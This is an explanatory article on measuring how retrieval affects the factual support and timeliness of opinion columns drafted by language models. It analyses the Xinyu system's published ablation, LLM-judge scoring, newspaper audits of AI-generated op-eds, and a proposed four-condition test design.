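# Measuring factual support and timeliness in opinion articles written by language models, with and without retrieval

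## Commentary written by language models, and what retrieval adds

A commentary is an opinion article that argues a position about a current event. Newspapers publish commentaries as columns, as editorials (which give the paper's own view) and as op-eds (which mostly come from outside contributors). A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft one in a minute or so. The model can rely on what it learned in training, or a program can first fetch relevant passages from a news database, a set of books or the web and give them to the model to write from. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is attractive for opinion writing because commentaries respond to the news and so need facts that are recent as well as correct, but it is harder to establish how much the fetched passages help with either.

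### The parts of a commentary

*Xinyu* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drafts commentaries in Chinese, but its terms for the parts of an article apply in any language. The peg is the specific aspect of an event that the commentary responds to. The main argument is the central point, and supporting arguments are additional points that substantiate it. Evidence is the data, facts or other information behind an argument.

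In an invented example, the event is the publication of the city of Calder's budget in November 2026. A columnist takes one item in the budget, a proposed rise in bus fares, as the peg, and argues that the council should drop it. One supporting argument is that higher fares drive passengers away. The evidence for it is a sentence about the previous fare rise: "In the year after the January 2024 fare rise, Calder's buses lost 18% of their passengers."

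That sentence is a checkable claim because the transit agency's counts could confirm or refute it. "The council should drop the rise" is a recommendation, and "it is unfair to close the budget gap at the expense of bus passengers" is a value judgement. A reader can reject both without disputing any facts. The value judgement may still depend on a checkable claim, for instance that bus passengers earn less than drivers.

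A single sentence often mixes several kinds of claim. "The disastrous 2024 fare rise cost the city a fifth of its passengers" contains a judgement ("disastrous"), a date and a quantity. It also contains a causal claim, which would be false if the passengers left for some other reason. Anyone checking the sentence has to separate these parts first.

Wu and colleagues say that the evidence in a commentary must not be fabricated and should preferably be new. A model that relies only on its training data has trouble with both requirements.

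### Writing from training, and writing from fetched passages

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. It usually gets facts right when they appear in thousands of documents. But Calder's passenger numbers may have appeared in only two local news stories, and training may have left no usable trace of them. The model can still follow "Calder's buses lost" with a plausible percentage, because a percentage is a likely continuation. Researchers call this a hallucination. Developers train models to hold back when they lack the information, with uneven success.

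Outdated training data cause a separate problem. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 has no information about a budget from November 2026. A person requesting a column about that budget will normally describe it in the prompt, so the draft may well get the budget itself right. But the model tends to fill the supporting paragraphs with older material, and nothing in the prose marks it as old. Coverage is also thin for the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens and the training data include only the earliest of that writing.

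Retrieval addresses both problems by adding relevant text to the prompt at the time of writing. A program, often the language model itself, first turns the point that needs evidence into a search query, such as "Calder bus passengers after 2024 fare rise". A search engine then runs the query against the evidence store, the collection of passages available to the system. Some engines match words. Others convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. Both methods rank passages by how well they fit the query, so a passage can rank highly even if it is wrong or out of date.

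The system then selects the few top-ranked passages, since a prompt has limited room and poor matches can make the draft worse. It adds them to the prompt, usually numbered, beside the peg and the argument. In their prompt for this step, Wu and colleagues tell the model to use the dates, data and viewpoints in the reference material and to annotate the draft with the reference numbers.

The model now writes the draft by prediction, as before. It is much more likely to give the correct figure, because the figure is in the prompt. But it can still misread a passage, or fill a gap from training and attach a reference number to that claim. Many current assistants repeat the cycle several times, using earlier results to guide new searches.

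A no-retrieval draft is one that a model writes without access to the evidence store. Comparing it with a draft from the full system shows what retrieval contributed, provided everything else stays the same. However, scoring hundreds of drafts by hand is slow.

Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge after it performed about as well as human annotators in a pilot study. A text-only judge is given the article but not its sources or a search tool.

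### Specific, supported, true and timely

The sentence about Calder's buses might have four properties that are easily confused. It is specific because it gives a place, a date and a figure, which a reader can see from the wording alone. The other three properties depend on things outside the sentence. It is supported if a source's content warrants it, true if the buses did lose 18% of their passengers, and timely if the evidence is recent enough for the argument and still holds on the day the column appears.

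If the model produced the 18% only because a percentage belonged in that position, and the agency's counts show a fall of 3%, the sentence is still as specific as before, but it is unsupported and false.

The passenger figure may also be correct, either by luck or because of something the model retained from training. But if the column links to a news story that mentions the fare rise and gives no passenger figures, an editor who follows the link will find no support for the number.

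A source can support a claim that is false, because the source itself may be mistaken. Suppose a local reporter misreads the agency's table and prints 18% where the table has 8%. If the search finds that story and the model copies the figure correctly, the column will be wrong even though retrieval worked as its designers intended.

A sentence can also be specific, supported and true, but out of date. Suppose the agency's table does show a fall of 18% for 2024, but passengers came back during 2025, and by November 2026 the buses carry more people than they did before the fare rise. The sentence is still true of 2024, but it is outdated as evidence that higher fares drive people away for good, and a column that leaves out the recovery misleads its readers. Recent evidence isn't necessarily accurate either, since a figure in a press release from the morning of publication may be an error.

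The plainer sentence "Fewer people took the bus after fares went up" could be supported, true and timely but barely specific. A cautious writer with good sources might prefer it, though it would look weaker than one with the invented 18%.

A text-only judge has difficulty here because it receives the same words in every version that keeps the 18%. It may catch an absurd number or a claim that conflicts with its training data, but it cannot look up Calder's passenger counts, so much of what it can grade is the wording.

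Retrieval makes the difficulty worse, because news stories and reports are full of names, dates and figures, and a draft that draws on them tends to contain more of these details. A higher score for the retrieval draft may therefore reflect better support for its claims or just more details. Retrieval can directly improve support, but it improves truth only as far as the sources are right, and timeliness only if the store holds newer material and the search ranks that material near the top.

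### AI text on the opinion pages

Newspapers already print opinion pieces that appear to contain AI-generated text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran articles through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Of 3,420 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% as mixed or AI-generated, compared with 0.71% of other articles in the same papers. In a larger set of opinion pieces going back to 2022, most writers with a flagged article were occasional contributors, and veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%.

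A flag is little help in determining how an article was written. Of the flagged opinion pieces from summer 2025, 86.5% were labeled mixed, so only about 0.6% of all the opinion pieces were labeled fully AI-generated. A mixed label could mean that the author had a chatbot polish two paragraphs or had it supply the evidence.

False alarms probably explain little of the total, since Pangram flagged just 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. Still, some of the audit's authors work for the company that makes Pangram. In the audit's check of 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, a competing detector, GPTZero, classed 108 as human. Individual cases can also stay in dispute. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Pangram attributed over 70% of a guest essay from November 2026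 to AI, but the essay's author denies using any.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, found a higher share among 310 guest pieces that the same three newspapers published over a month in summer 2026. Pangram labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or about 16% together. This count excludes staff columnists, who rarely trigger the detector, so the increase from the earlier 4.56% to 16% overstates any growth.

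Russell and colleagues assessed accuracy separately by manually reviewing 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. They define a hallucination as text that is fluent and coherent "but factually incorrect or unfaithful to the source material", which covers both false and unsupported claims.

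Their examples show how differently such claims can fail:

- One article put the share of adult American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, at 52%. The researchers give 19%.
- The same article, from 2025, referred to "former President Trump", a description that had gone out of date that January.
- Another article quoted speakers at a local board meeting in words that do not appear in the meeting's transcript.

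The large gap between 41% and 5% cannot be assumed to hold for op-eds. The sample came from general news, much of it local, and included only articles with the full AI-generated label, which is rare on the opinion pages of the big papers. AI-labelled articles are also more common in smaller papers, so lighter editing may account for part of the difference. The audit also does not establish which tools the writers used. Some may have used a chatbot with web search and others one without, so the 41% is not an error rate for either kind of draft.

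Opinion editors had to take a position on AI-written commentary in August 2026, after the Wall Street Journal ran an op-ed that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended it in a statement quoted by Albergotti, saying that what matters is whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, in Talking Biz News, reports that Gigot's own staff are not allowed to use AI to draft columns. The New York Times also bars the use of AI to draft guest essays, and the Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that they did not use it to create or manipulate their submissions.

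Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, asked opinion editors at 24 US newspapers whether they would accept AI-written op-eds. None of those who replied would, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Los Angeles Times allows outside contributors to use AI for research but not to submit AI-generated text. A contributor could follow that rule and still copy an unsupported figure, such as 18%, from a chatbot's answer into a paragraph they wrote themselves.

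## A published test: the Xinyu system with and without its evidence store

Wu and colleagues presented Xinyu in August 2024 at KDD, an annual data mining conference. They built it for professional commentators, and several of the researchers list addresses at Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Their evaluation included a retrieval ablation, in which they removed retrieval from the system and kept the rest fixed. Articles written with retrieval scored much higher on evidence and slightly higher on timeliness.

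Newer models have since replaced every model in the test, so repeating it today would probably produce gaps of a different size. The test is still worth reading closely because Wu and colleagues printed their prompts, described their evidence store and worked through one article step by step, which is enough detail to examine what the scores measured.

### Five writing steps

Xinyu uses LLaMA2-13B, an openly available model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it further on 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of Chinese and English text. They then fine-tuned it on 400,000 worked examples, some made for the individual writing steps and some general.

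Left to run automatically, the system works as follows:

1. **Peg.** A search engine looks up the event from keywords, and the model condenses the top three results into a peg.
2. **Main argument.** The model proposes main arguments in ten directions, among them finance, technology and sports. A smaller model ranks the candidates.
3. **Supporting arguments.** The model writes several of these from the main argument, the event details and a chosen structure, which can be parallel, progressive or contrasting. It decides for itself how many to write.
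4. **Evidence.** The system searches the evidence store for each supporting argument, and the model writes a passage of evidence from the results.
5. **Title and ending.** The model writes both from the text so far, and the system joins all the parts.

A commentator can edit the output of any step, or write the peg by hand.

Wu and colleagues trained the ranking model on 240,000 pairs of texts from opinion-sharing platforms such as Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They treated the text with more likes in each pair as the better one, assuming that likes indicate novelty and objectivity, though likes are a rough guide to either. The ranking affects evidence only indirectly, by changing which argument the evidence has to support.

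Xinyu uses the evidence store only at step 4. Step 1 fetches material from a search engine, and it still does so when the store is switched off. A draft from Xinyu "without retrieval" therefore still starts from an up-to-date description of the event.

### What the store contains

The store holds 200,000 records of events and 110,000 passages that Wu and colleagues made by splitting up classic books on law, finance and other subjects.

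To build the event records, the system collects article titles each day from a website's list of trending stories. A language model then summarises the event behind each title, assigns it to one of the ten directions, extracts six elements (time, place, people, cause, process and result) and writes a paragraph from them. Wu and colleagues say that the model receives the title but don't mention the article's text. If the model worked from titles alone, it had to fill in times, places and causes itself, and some records would have contained invented details before any commentary drew on them. But the passages in their printed example read like sentences from news stories, so at least part of the store seems to hold original text.

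Xinyu searched its evidence store with Elasticsearch, a common search engine, using the supporting argument itself as the query. This tends to favour passages that agree with the argument. The engine gives each stored passage a similarity score, and the cut-off in the experiment was 0.6, so the number of passages that reach the model varies from one argument to the next.

The daily updates make new material available to the search, but Wu and colleagues do not describe any preference for newer records or any step that removes superseded ones.

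### Forty-one events and a text-only judge

Wu and colleagues took their 41 test cases from "Three Commentaries", a series of commentaries on People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. The topics ranged from economics and technology to sport and art. Xinyu and nine other models each wrote about the same events, and GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 10 on structure, logic, argument, evidence and language.

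Wu and colleagues define the evidence dimension as the "specificity and appropriateness of the evidence used". This definition doesn't require the evidence to be true or supported, so an invented statistic can score well. GPT-4 judged the commentary from its text alone. It received the commentary, a description of what deserves 10, 8, 6 points and so on, and an instruction to let "no factors other than the text" affect its judgement.

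To validate the judge, Wu and colleagues compared its scores with those of human annotators on 30 randomly selected commentaries. They used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The coefficient was 0.66 for evidence, and for the other dimensions it ranged from 0.64 for language to 0.73 for argument. Squaring 0.66 gives 0.44, so the human scores account for about 44% of the variation in GPT-4's evidence scores.

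Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is competent for the task, and the correlation shows that it ranked commentaries in roughly the same order as people did. However, Wu and colleagues do not say that the annotators looked anything up. If the annotators, like GPT-4, read only the article, a shared liking for detailed prose would raise the correlation, which would then measure agreement about how well-evidenced an article looks.

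Wu and colleagues also note that GPT-4 rarely gives very low scores. The nine other models all score between 7.80 and 8.40 on structure, logic, argument and language, but between 4.55 and 6.39 on evidence. Wu and colleagues do not list scores for the 41 published commentaries, which would have shown how GPT-4 rates evidence that professional editors had approved.

In a separate trial, people with a journalism background wrote commentaries on ten of the events, with and without Xinyu. The average time fell from more than four hours to 20 minutes, and the assisted articles scored as well as the manual ones. The scoring did not include fact-checking, so the assisted articles may have contained more errors.

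### The lead over GPT-4

Xinyu's overall score was 7.93, the highest in the main comparison, and GPT-4 came second with 7.78. The overall score is the plain average of the five dimensions:

| | Structure | Logic | Argument | Evidence | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinyu | 8.00 | 8.20 | 8.00 | 7.41 | 8.05 | 7.93 |
| GPT-4 | 8.05 | 8.40 | 8.05 | 6.02 | 8.38 | 7.78 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +1.39 | −0.33 | +0.15 |

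Xinyu scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-4 on evidence and a total of 0.63 points lower on the other four dimensions. The net gain of 0.76 points, divided across the five dimensions, gives Xinyu an average lead of 0.15. Without evidence, the averages are 8.06 for Xinyu and 8.22 for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues credit the lead mainly to "argument and evidence", but in their results Xinyu scored slightly lower than GPT-4 on argument.

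The result also depends on weighting the dimensions equally. Evidence makes up a fifth of the overall score. If it made up less than about a tenth, with the rest shared equally among the other dimensions, GPT-4 would score higher than Xinyu. An editor might reasonably want evidence to count for more than a fifth if the evidence score measures what the editor cares about, and Xinyu's lead would then grow.

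The 1.39-point difference does not isolate the value of retrieval, because GPT-4 is a different model and wrote each commentary in a single step. The prompt for GPT-4 and the other baselines also included the title of the real commentary and between zero and three of its arguments, each with the evidence from the published article, whereas Xinyu received only the event details. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the prompt included no arguments. If this was rare, GPT-4 scored only 6.02 for evidence even though its prompt usually contained a professional columnist's evidence, which would cast some doubt on the score. If it was common, most of the baseline articles were ordinary drafts written without retrieval.

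### Removing the store

The ablation is a much cleaner comparison, since the model and the writing steps stay the same. Wu and colleagues ran Xinyu without the store, with the event records only, and with both events and books. GPT-4 scored the evidence and people scored its timeliness:

| Version of Xinyu | Evidence | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Without the store | 5.60 | 8.85 |
| With events | 7.14 | 9.10 |
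| With events and books | 7.41 | 9.30 |

The event records raised the evidence score by 1.54 points and the books added 0.27, so events account for about 85% of the gain. Without the store, Xinyu scored 5.60 for evidence, below GPT-4 (6.02) and close to Baichuan2-Turbo, a Chinese commercial model (5.63). Wu and colleagues do not report this version's scores on the other four dimensions. If those scores were unchanged, its overall score would be 7.57, lower than those of five of the nine other models, so Xinyu's first place in the comparison seems to come from the store.

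In another ablation, Wu and colleagues removed the ranking of arguments but kept the evidence store, and the evidence score fell from 7.41 to 7.31. A change elsewhere in the system, or chance, can therefore move the score by a tenth of a point. The 0.27 gain for the books is not far above that, and Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The 1.54 gain for events is about fifteen times the 0.10 drop and much harder to dismiss.

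But the gap may overstate the benefit of retrieval. The fine-tuning examples for the evidence step all included reference passages in the input, so with the store switched off, the model had to write evidence without the kind of material it was trained to use. A model fine-tuned to write without references might have done better than 5.60, and would be a fairer comparison for a newspaper deciding whether a store is worth building.

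Some of the gain also came from the study's design, since Wu and colleagues told the model to use details from the reference passages and told the judge to reward specificity. They did not count the details in the drafts or check the claims against the retrieved passages, so we don't know how much of the 1.54 points reflects better support.

### Better evidence in worse prose

The results do contain evidence against the simplest sceptical reading, in which GPT-4 just gives higher marks to articles that read well. Wu and colleagues also put five other models through Xinyu's whole framework, meaning the five steps, the ranking and the store. Each row below compares a model's one-step commentary with what it wrote inside the framework:

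| Model | Evidence, one step | Evidence, framework | Language, one step | Language, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.02 | 8.17 | 8.38 | 8.50 |
| Baichuan2-Turbo | 5.63 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 7.80 |
| Qwen-72B | 5.28 | 7.80 | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 4.78 | 6.49 | 8.05 | 6.23 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 4.55 | 6.80 | 7.95 | 6.20 |

(Wu and colleagues label some of these models slightly differently in the two experiments, with or without "Chat", but they compare the two Qwen-72B results directly.)

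The most informative case is Qwen-14B-Chat, a small model from Alibaba, which wrote worse inside the framework. Its language score fell by 1.75 points, its structure score from 8.05 to 5.60 and its logic score from 7.88 to 6.25, but its evidence score rose by 2.25. Baichuan2-13B followed the same pattern. If the judge had scored evidence by general polish, both models' evidence scores would have fallen. Wu and colleagues suspect the writing got worse because models of this size cannot write step by step without being fine-tuned for it.

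GPT-4 must therefore have been responding to some property of the evidence itself, and that property increased in all five models. It may still have been the amount of detail, because the framework supplies statistics along with everything else, and statistics make even a badly organised paragraph more specific. The comparison is also less tidy than the ablation, because the framework changes several things at once and the one-step drafts may have included evidence from the real commentaries. It makes a pure fluency effect unlikely but doesn't settle whether GPT-4 was responding to specificity.

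### Why timeliness was high without retrieval

Wu and colleagues had people score timeliness because GPT-4, with its knowledge cutoff, could not tell whether a piece of evidence was recent. The raters evidently applied a similar standard, since their agreement had a kappa of more than 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement. Wu and colleagues do not report the standard, whether the raters searched for newer figures, or whether they saw the evidence alone or the whole article.

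Without the evidence store, timeliness averaged 8.85 out of 10. The full store added 0.45, a small gain partly because the score was already close to the maximum. The high score without the store seems odd at first, because the model had to produce its evidence from memory.

The event details are the most likely explanation. Xinyu writes its arguments from a description of a current event, and those arguments then go into the prompt for the evidence step. In the printed example about long-term care insurance, the text supplied as the supporting argument opens with the government's release of new rules. A paragraph that discusses a recent announcement looks current even if the model adds no other recent information.

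Another printed example fits this explanation. Its peg is that dense nets in a national reserve are killing protected birds, some of which end up as food in restaurants. The most concrete evidence in the extract from Xinyu's commentary is that undercover reporters found bird carcasses going to local restaurants. GPT-4's one-step commentary is less specific to the case, recommending drones, satellite monitoring and international cooperation. Wu and colleagues consider Xinyu's evidence more convincing, which seems fair. But the restaurants were already in the peg, so the model could have mentioned them without the evidence store.

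Vague writing could also have kept the score high. A sentence such as "an ageing society needs more carers" contains no date or figure that could become outdated, so a rater looking for old evidence would find nothing to mark down. The model's extra training may also have included fairly recent news, but Wu and colleagues do not give the dates of the 500 billion tokens.

It is harder to explain why adding classic works to the store raised timeliness by 0.20, almost as much as the 0.25 from 200,000 event records that the system updates daily, since old books cannot make evidence more recent. Perhaps the raters gave some credit for evidence that suited the argument, or for a better article generally. A legal principle from a classic text also goes out of date more slowly than a statistic, so the books may have helped by displacing weaker or older event records from the prompt. The gain could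 also be chance, since a one-point rise in eight of the 41 articles would produce it. If the raters did reward fit or general quality, they probably did so for the event records too, and only part of the 0.25 would be a gain in recency.

### The long-term care example

The paper's appendix follows one commentary through all five steps. The event is the release for public comment of two sets of draft rules for China's long-term care insurance, which helps pay for the care of people who can no longer look after themselves. One set covers how to assess an applicant's level of disability, and the other covers the institutions that carry out the assessments. Xinyu's main argument, in the "social" direction, is that the rules will improve the insurance system, relieve people's difficulties and help the industry develop. Four parallel supporting arguments follow, one of which describes the insurance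 as a way to lighten the burden on families.

For that argument, Wu and colleagues print both the reference passages and the evidence the model wrote from them. The evidence includes the claims that China's population aged 60 and over "has approached 250 million" and that more than 40 million older people are living with disabilities.

Neither figure appears in the four reference passages:

- One passage describes insurance companies that are building service platforms for long-term care.
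- Another quotes a manager at the insurer Taikang, who argues that the whole industry has to develop the product together.
- The third is a headline announcing the "2018-2019 China Long-Term Care Research Report".
- The last credits the cities piloting the insurance with making residents happier.

Wu and colleagues may have shortened the passages for print, since one passage begins in the middle of a list and another is only a headline. Their appendix also contains at least one error, because it gives the article's ending, word for word, as the title. The full passages may therefore have contained the two figures. But the model was instructed to add reference numbers to its text, and the sentence with the figures has none, so readers can't trace them.

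The two figures were circulating together at the time. Huanqiu's *社保“第六险”来了!今后我们养老能靠它吗?*, a Chinese news article about the expansion of the insurance pilots in 2020, reports 254 million people aged 60 and over at the end of 2019, more than 40 million of them fully or partly disabled. It also cites the care report named in the headline. Xinyu could have taken its figures from a longer version of a fetched passage, in which case retrieval supplied the evidence. It could also have taken them from similar articles in its training data, and then retrieval only appeared to supply the evidence.

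The sentence does well on specificity and appropriateness because it contains two large numbers, both relevant to the need for care. Wu and colleagues do not report this article's score or whether it was one of the 41 test cases.

The population figure was also out of date when Xinyu wrote the article. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2019), 249.49 million people were aged 60 or over at the end of 2018, which closely matches "approached 250 million." A year later the number had passed 250 million. Xinyu cannot have written the article before July 2020, because the article's references include a headline announcing the care report, which was released on July 8, 2020, according to NLI Research Institute (2020), a Japanese research body.

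Xinyu's number for the population aged 60 and over was probably about four years old. The government issued the final rules on assessing disability in December 2023, according to Huanqiu, and the rules on assessment institutions had followed by early May 2024, according to Xinhua's *China improves regulation of long-term care insurance schemes* (2024). A consultation on the drafts comes before the final rules, so the event most likely took place in 2023. The latest count available for most of that year, in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2023), put that population at 280.04 million at the end of 2022. Xinyu's number was about 30 million too low. By the end of 2023 the population had reached 296.97 million, according to the bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2024), and the gap had grown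 to 47 million.

The commentary claims that China has a large and growing need for care, and the correct number would have supported that claim more strongly than the outdated one. An editor would still want to fix the error, but it is easy to miss because the sentence uses the word "currently" and gives no year. A person rating its timeliness would have had to know the latest count or look it up.

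The figure for disability is harder to assess. *供需平衡视角下长期护理保险的实施效果* (周 and 赵, 2024), a study of the effects of long-term care insurance, attributes to a national sample survey the estimate that about 40 million older people, or 18.3%, were disabled. Dividing 40 million by 18.3% gives an older population of roughly 219 million. China had 249 million older people by the end of 2018, so the survey must predate that, and Xinyu's sentence appears to combine numbers from two years.

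Other sources give lower numbers. The care report in Xinyu's references found that 11.8% of older people in the 23 cities it covered were moderately or severely disabled. Applied to 250 million people, that rate would give about 30 million, although the cities may not be typical of the country. A more recent official figure, in eHangzhou's *Long-term care insurance rolled out* (2026), is about 35 million at the end of 2025, when the population aged 60 and over had reached 323 million. The sources probably count different groups, though the number of disabled older people may have fallen even as the older population grew. The 40 million in the 2020 news article includes people who are partly disabled, whereas the 35 million covers those whose disabilities require long-term care. An editor would need to decide which group the commentary means before updating the number.

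## Setting up a fair comparison between drafts with and without retrieval

A newsroom that wants to know what retrieval adds to its columns needs to compare drafts that differ only in the passages the model received. Removing the evidence store from a writing system tends to change other things too, and any of those changes could cause a difference in scores that has little to do with evidence.

### What has to stay the same

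All the drafts should come from the same version of the same model, with the same settings. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to generate every draft for an event on the same day than to finish one condition before starting the next. The level of reasoning effort, which is adjustable in many current models, should be the same because a model that reasons for longer may recall more or catch more of its own mistakes.

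The prompts for both drafts should give the peg and the event details in the same words. If one draft starts from a full news summary and the other from a headline, the comparison partly measures the effect of the summary. Evaluators also have to decide which facts belong in the description of the event and which count as evidence. For the Calder column, the description would include the budget and the proposed fare rise but not the passenger losses after the 2024 rise, because those are what retrieval is meant to find.

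Retrieval can also change what a column argues. In *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote opinions for and against a series of statements, and the opinions were slightly less varied when the model also received retrieved passages. If one Calder draft opposes the fare rise and the other accepts a smaller one, they need different evidence, and a judge may favour one draft because of its position. The easiest solution is to outline the main and supporting arguments in advance and use the same outline in every condition.

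A fixed outline prevents a model from dropping an argument that the search undermines. For example, a search might show that Calder's passenger numbers recovered during 2025. A good columnist would then drop the claim that higher fares drive people away for good, but a model with a fixed outline can only soften it. Measuring how much retrieval improves the choice of arguments requires a separate run, in which the model chooses them after the search.

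Length matters because a longer draft has room for more claims, both supported and unsupported. A range such as 700 to 800 words is enough to control for this, as long as drafts outside the range are handled the same way in every condition.

The instructions are the hardest part to keep constant with and without retrieval. "Use the dates and figures in the reference material" makes no sense in a prompt that has no reference material. But if only the retrieval prompt asks for dates and figures, that instruction alone will lead the retrieval drafts to contain more of them. Both prompts can instead say, "Support each argument with evidence. If reference passages follow, use them where they are relevant."

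Requests about style should also be the same in both conditions. *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (2025) found that people preferred counter-arguments rewritten in a particular style to the models' original versions, so asking for a livelier tone in only one condition could by itself shift the ratings. The judge's copies should also omit reference numbers, since these reveal which drafts used retrieval.

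### Four conditions

The two obvious conditions to compare are no retrieval and normal retrieval, in which the system searches the store as it would in daily use. The difference in results between them is the total effect of supplying passages. Part of that effect could come simply from having a few thousand words of news text in the prompt, which may lead the model to write more like a news report or to copy details irrelevant to the argument.

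A third condition, with irrelevant passages of equal length, tests for this. The simplest way to build it is to swap passages between events. For example, the Calder draft might get the passages retrieved for a column on fishing quotas, trimmed to the same length as the Calder passages. The swapped passages come from the same store and read much the same, but a person should check that none of them happens to help the argument.

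If the drafts with irrelevant passages score higher on evidence than the drafts without any, the judge is probably rewarding borrowed detail or the change in style, since the passages cannot have supported the argument. If they score lower, the irrelevant text has distracted the model, and the gap in scores between drafts with normal passages and drafts with irrelevant ones will overstate the benefit of retrieval. The comparison therefore needs the no-retrieval condition as well as the irrelevant one.

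In the fourth condition, a journalist who knows the subject picks the passages by hand, from the same store and up to the same total length. If these drafts are much better than the normal ones, the search engine is missing useful material. If they still contain many unsupported claims, the problem is probably in how the model uses the passages, and a better search engine won't fix it. The journalist can't use the open web, because the comparison would then test both the store's coverage and the search engine.

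| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Normal retrieval against no retrieval | The total effect of supplying passages |
| Irrelevant passages against no retrieval | The effect of extra text in the prompt |
| Normal retrieval against irrelevant passages | The effect of what the passages contain |
| Expert passages against normal retrieval | The room for improvement in the search |

A team can add further conditions to the same design, such as a store without its most recent records, provided each one differs from some other condition in a single respect. When several things change at once, their effects can't be separated. *REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes operational reports for a supercomputing centre. A plain language model produced a passing report 4.4% of the time, a version with ordinary retrieval 6.4%, and the full system 68.6%. The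 large increase came with a version that added source planning, structured records and the researchers' own rules about evidence together. Konate and colleagues warn that cumulative ablations of this kind measure combined effects.

### Models that expect passages, and models that search anyway

A model fine-tuned only on examples that include reference passages, as Xinyu's was, is at a disadvantage without them. It may produce thin prose or cite reference numbers that match no passage.

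One fix is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same examples with the passages deleted, but this also requires removing any figures in the answers that came from those passages. Otherwise, the copy would learn to produce precise figures with nothing in the prompt to base them on. It is usually simpler to use a general-purpose model in all four conditions. A newsroom testing its own fine-tuned system can add a general-purpose model without retrieval as a second baseline.

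General-purpose models have the opposite problem, because chatbot apps often search the web without being asked when a request concerns recent events. A "no-retrieval" draft about the Calder budget might then contain that morning's news. It could score almost as well as the draft from the store, and the newsroom would wrongly conclude that the store is useless.

Developers' interfaces to the models usually let a program leave out search, browsing and file tools, and these should be off in every condition. Otherwise, the model's own search would add passages from outside the store in the normal retrieval condition, and could find the relevant passages in the condition that supplies irrelevant ones. Each draft also needs a new session with no memory of earlier ones, or the model may reuse a figure from passages it received before. Removing the tools is more reliable than telling the model not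 to search, and the log of each run will show that no search took place.

Newsrooms choosing between building a store and relying on the model's built-in search can run the built-in search as a fifth condition.

### Choosing events on both sides of the knowledge cutoff

The no-retrieval draft should do best on events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model may have learned the relevant facts in training. A gap between the drafts on these events shows what retrieval adds even when the model could have learned the facts, such as local statistics it didn't retain. For events after the cutoff, which newsrooms cover every day, the model without retrieval has only the description in the prompt and older background knowledge. If the gap is much wider for these events, the difference is probably due to the new information that retrieval supplies.

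The two groups should cover similar subjects. If the older events are mostly elections and the newer ones mostly budgets, the subjects could explain the difference. Leaving out the months around the cutoff also helps, because training data are sparse just before it and developers' stated dates are approximate.

The best evidence for a column about a recent event can be old. Calder's budget dates from November 2026, but the passenger losses date from 2024 and might appear in the training data of a model with a January 2026 cutoff. The date of each piece of evidence is therefore worth recording along with the date of the event.

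Recent events are the better test of timeliness because older events carry two further risks. The training data may include published columns about the same event, so the model can repeat a columnist's evidence from memory. The data also include what happened next, so a model writing "as of March 2025" may use a figure from that autumn, which no columnist could have had in March. The search needs a date limit so that the store does not supply later information too, and checkers should flag any such information in the drafts.

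The rule for choosing events should be set before anyone sees a draft. Taking the subject of every third editorial in a given period would be enough. Someone who picks events by hand may favour ones with plenty of statistics, on which retrieval is bound to look useful.

### Vague, silent or invented

A model that lacks a fact can stay vague ("fewer people took the bus after fares went up") or invent a figure such as 18%. It can also abstain, by leaving a placeholder for the passenger figures or declining to write about a budget it has no information on.

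Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed anyway. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In results from around September, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 12% for a model called G9v3-3B. The firm updated the questions in late October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

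Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the model with a rate of 59% answers about 24 incorrectly, while the model with a rate of 12% answers about five incorrectly and declines the other 35.

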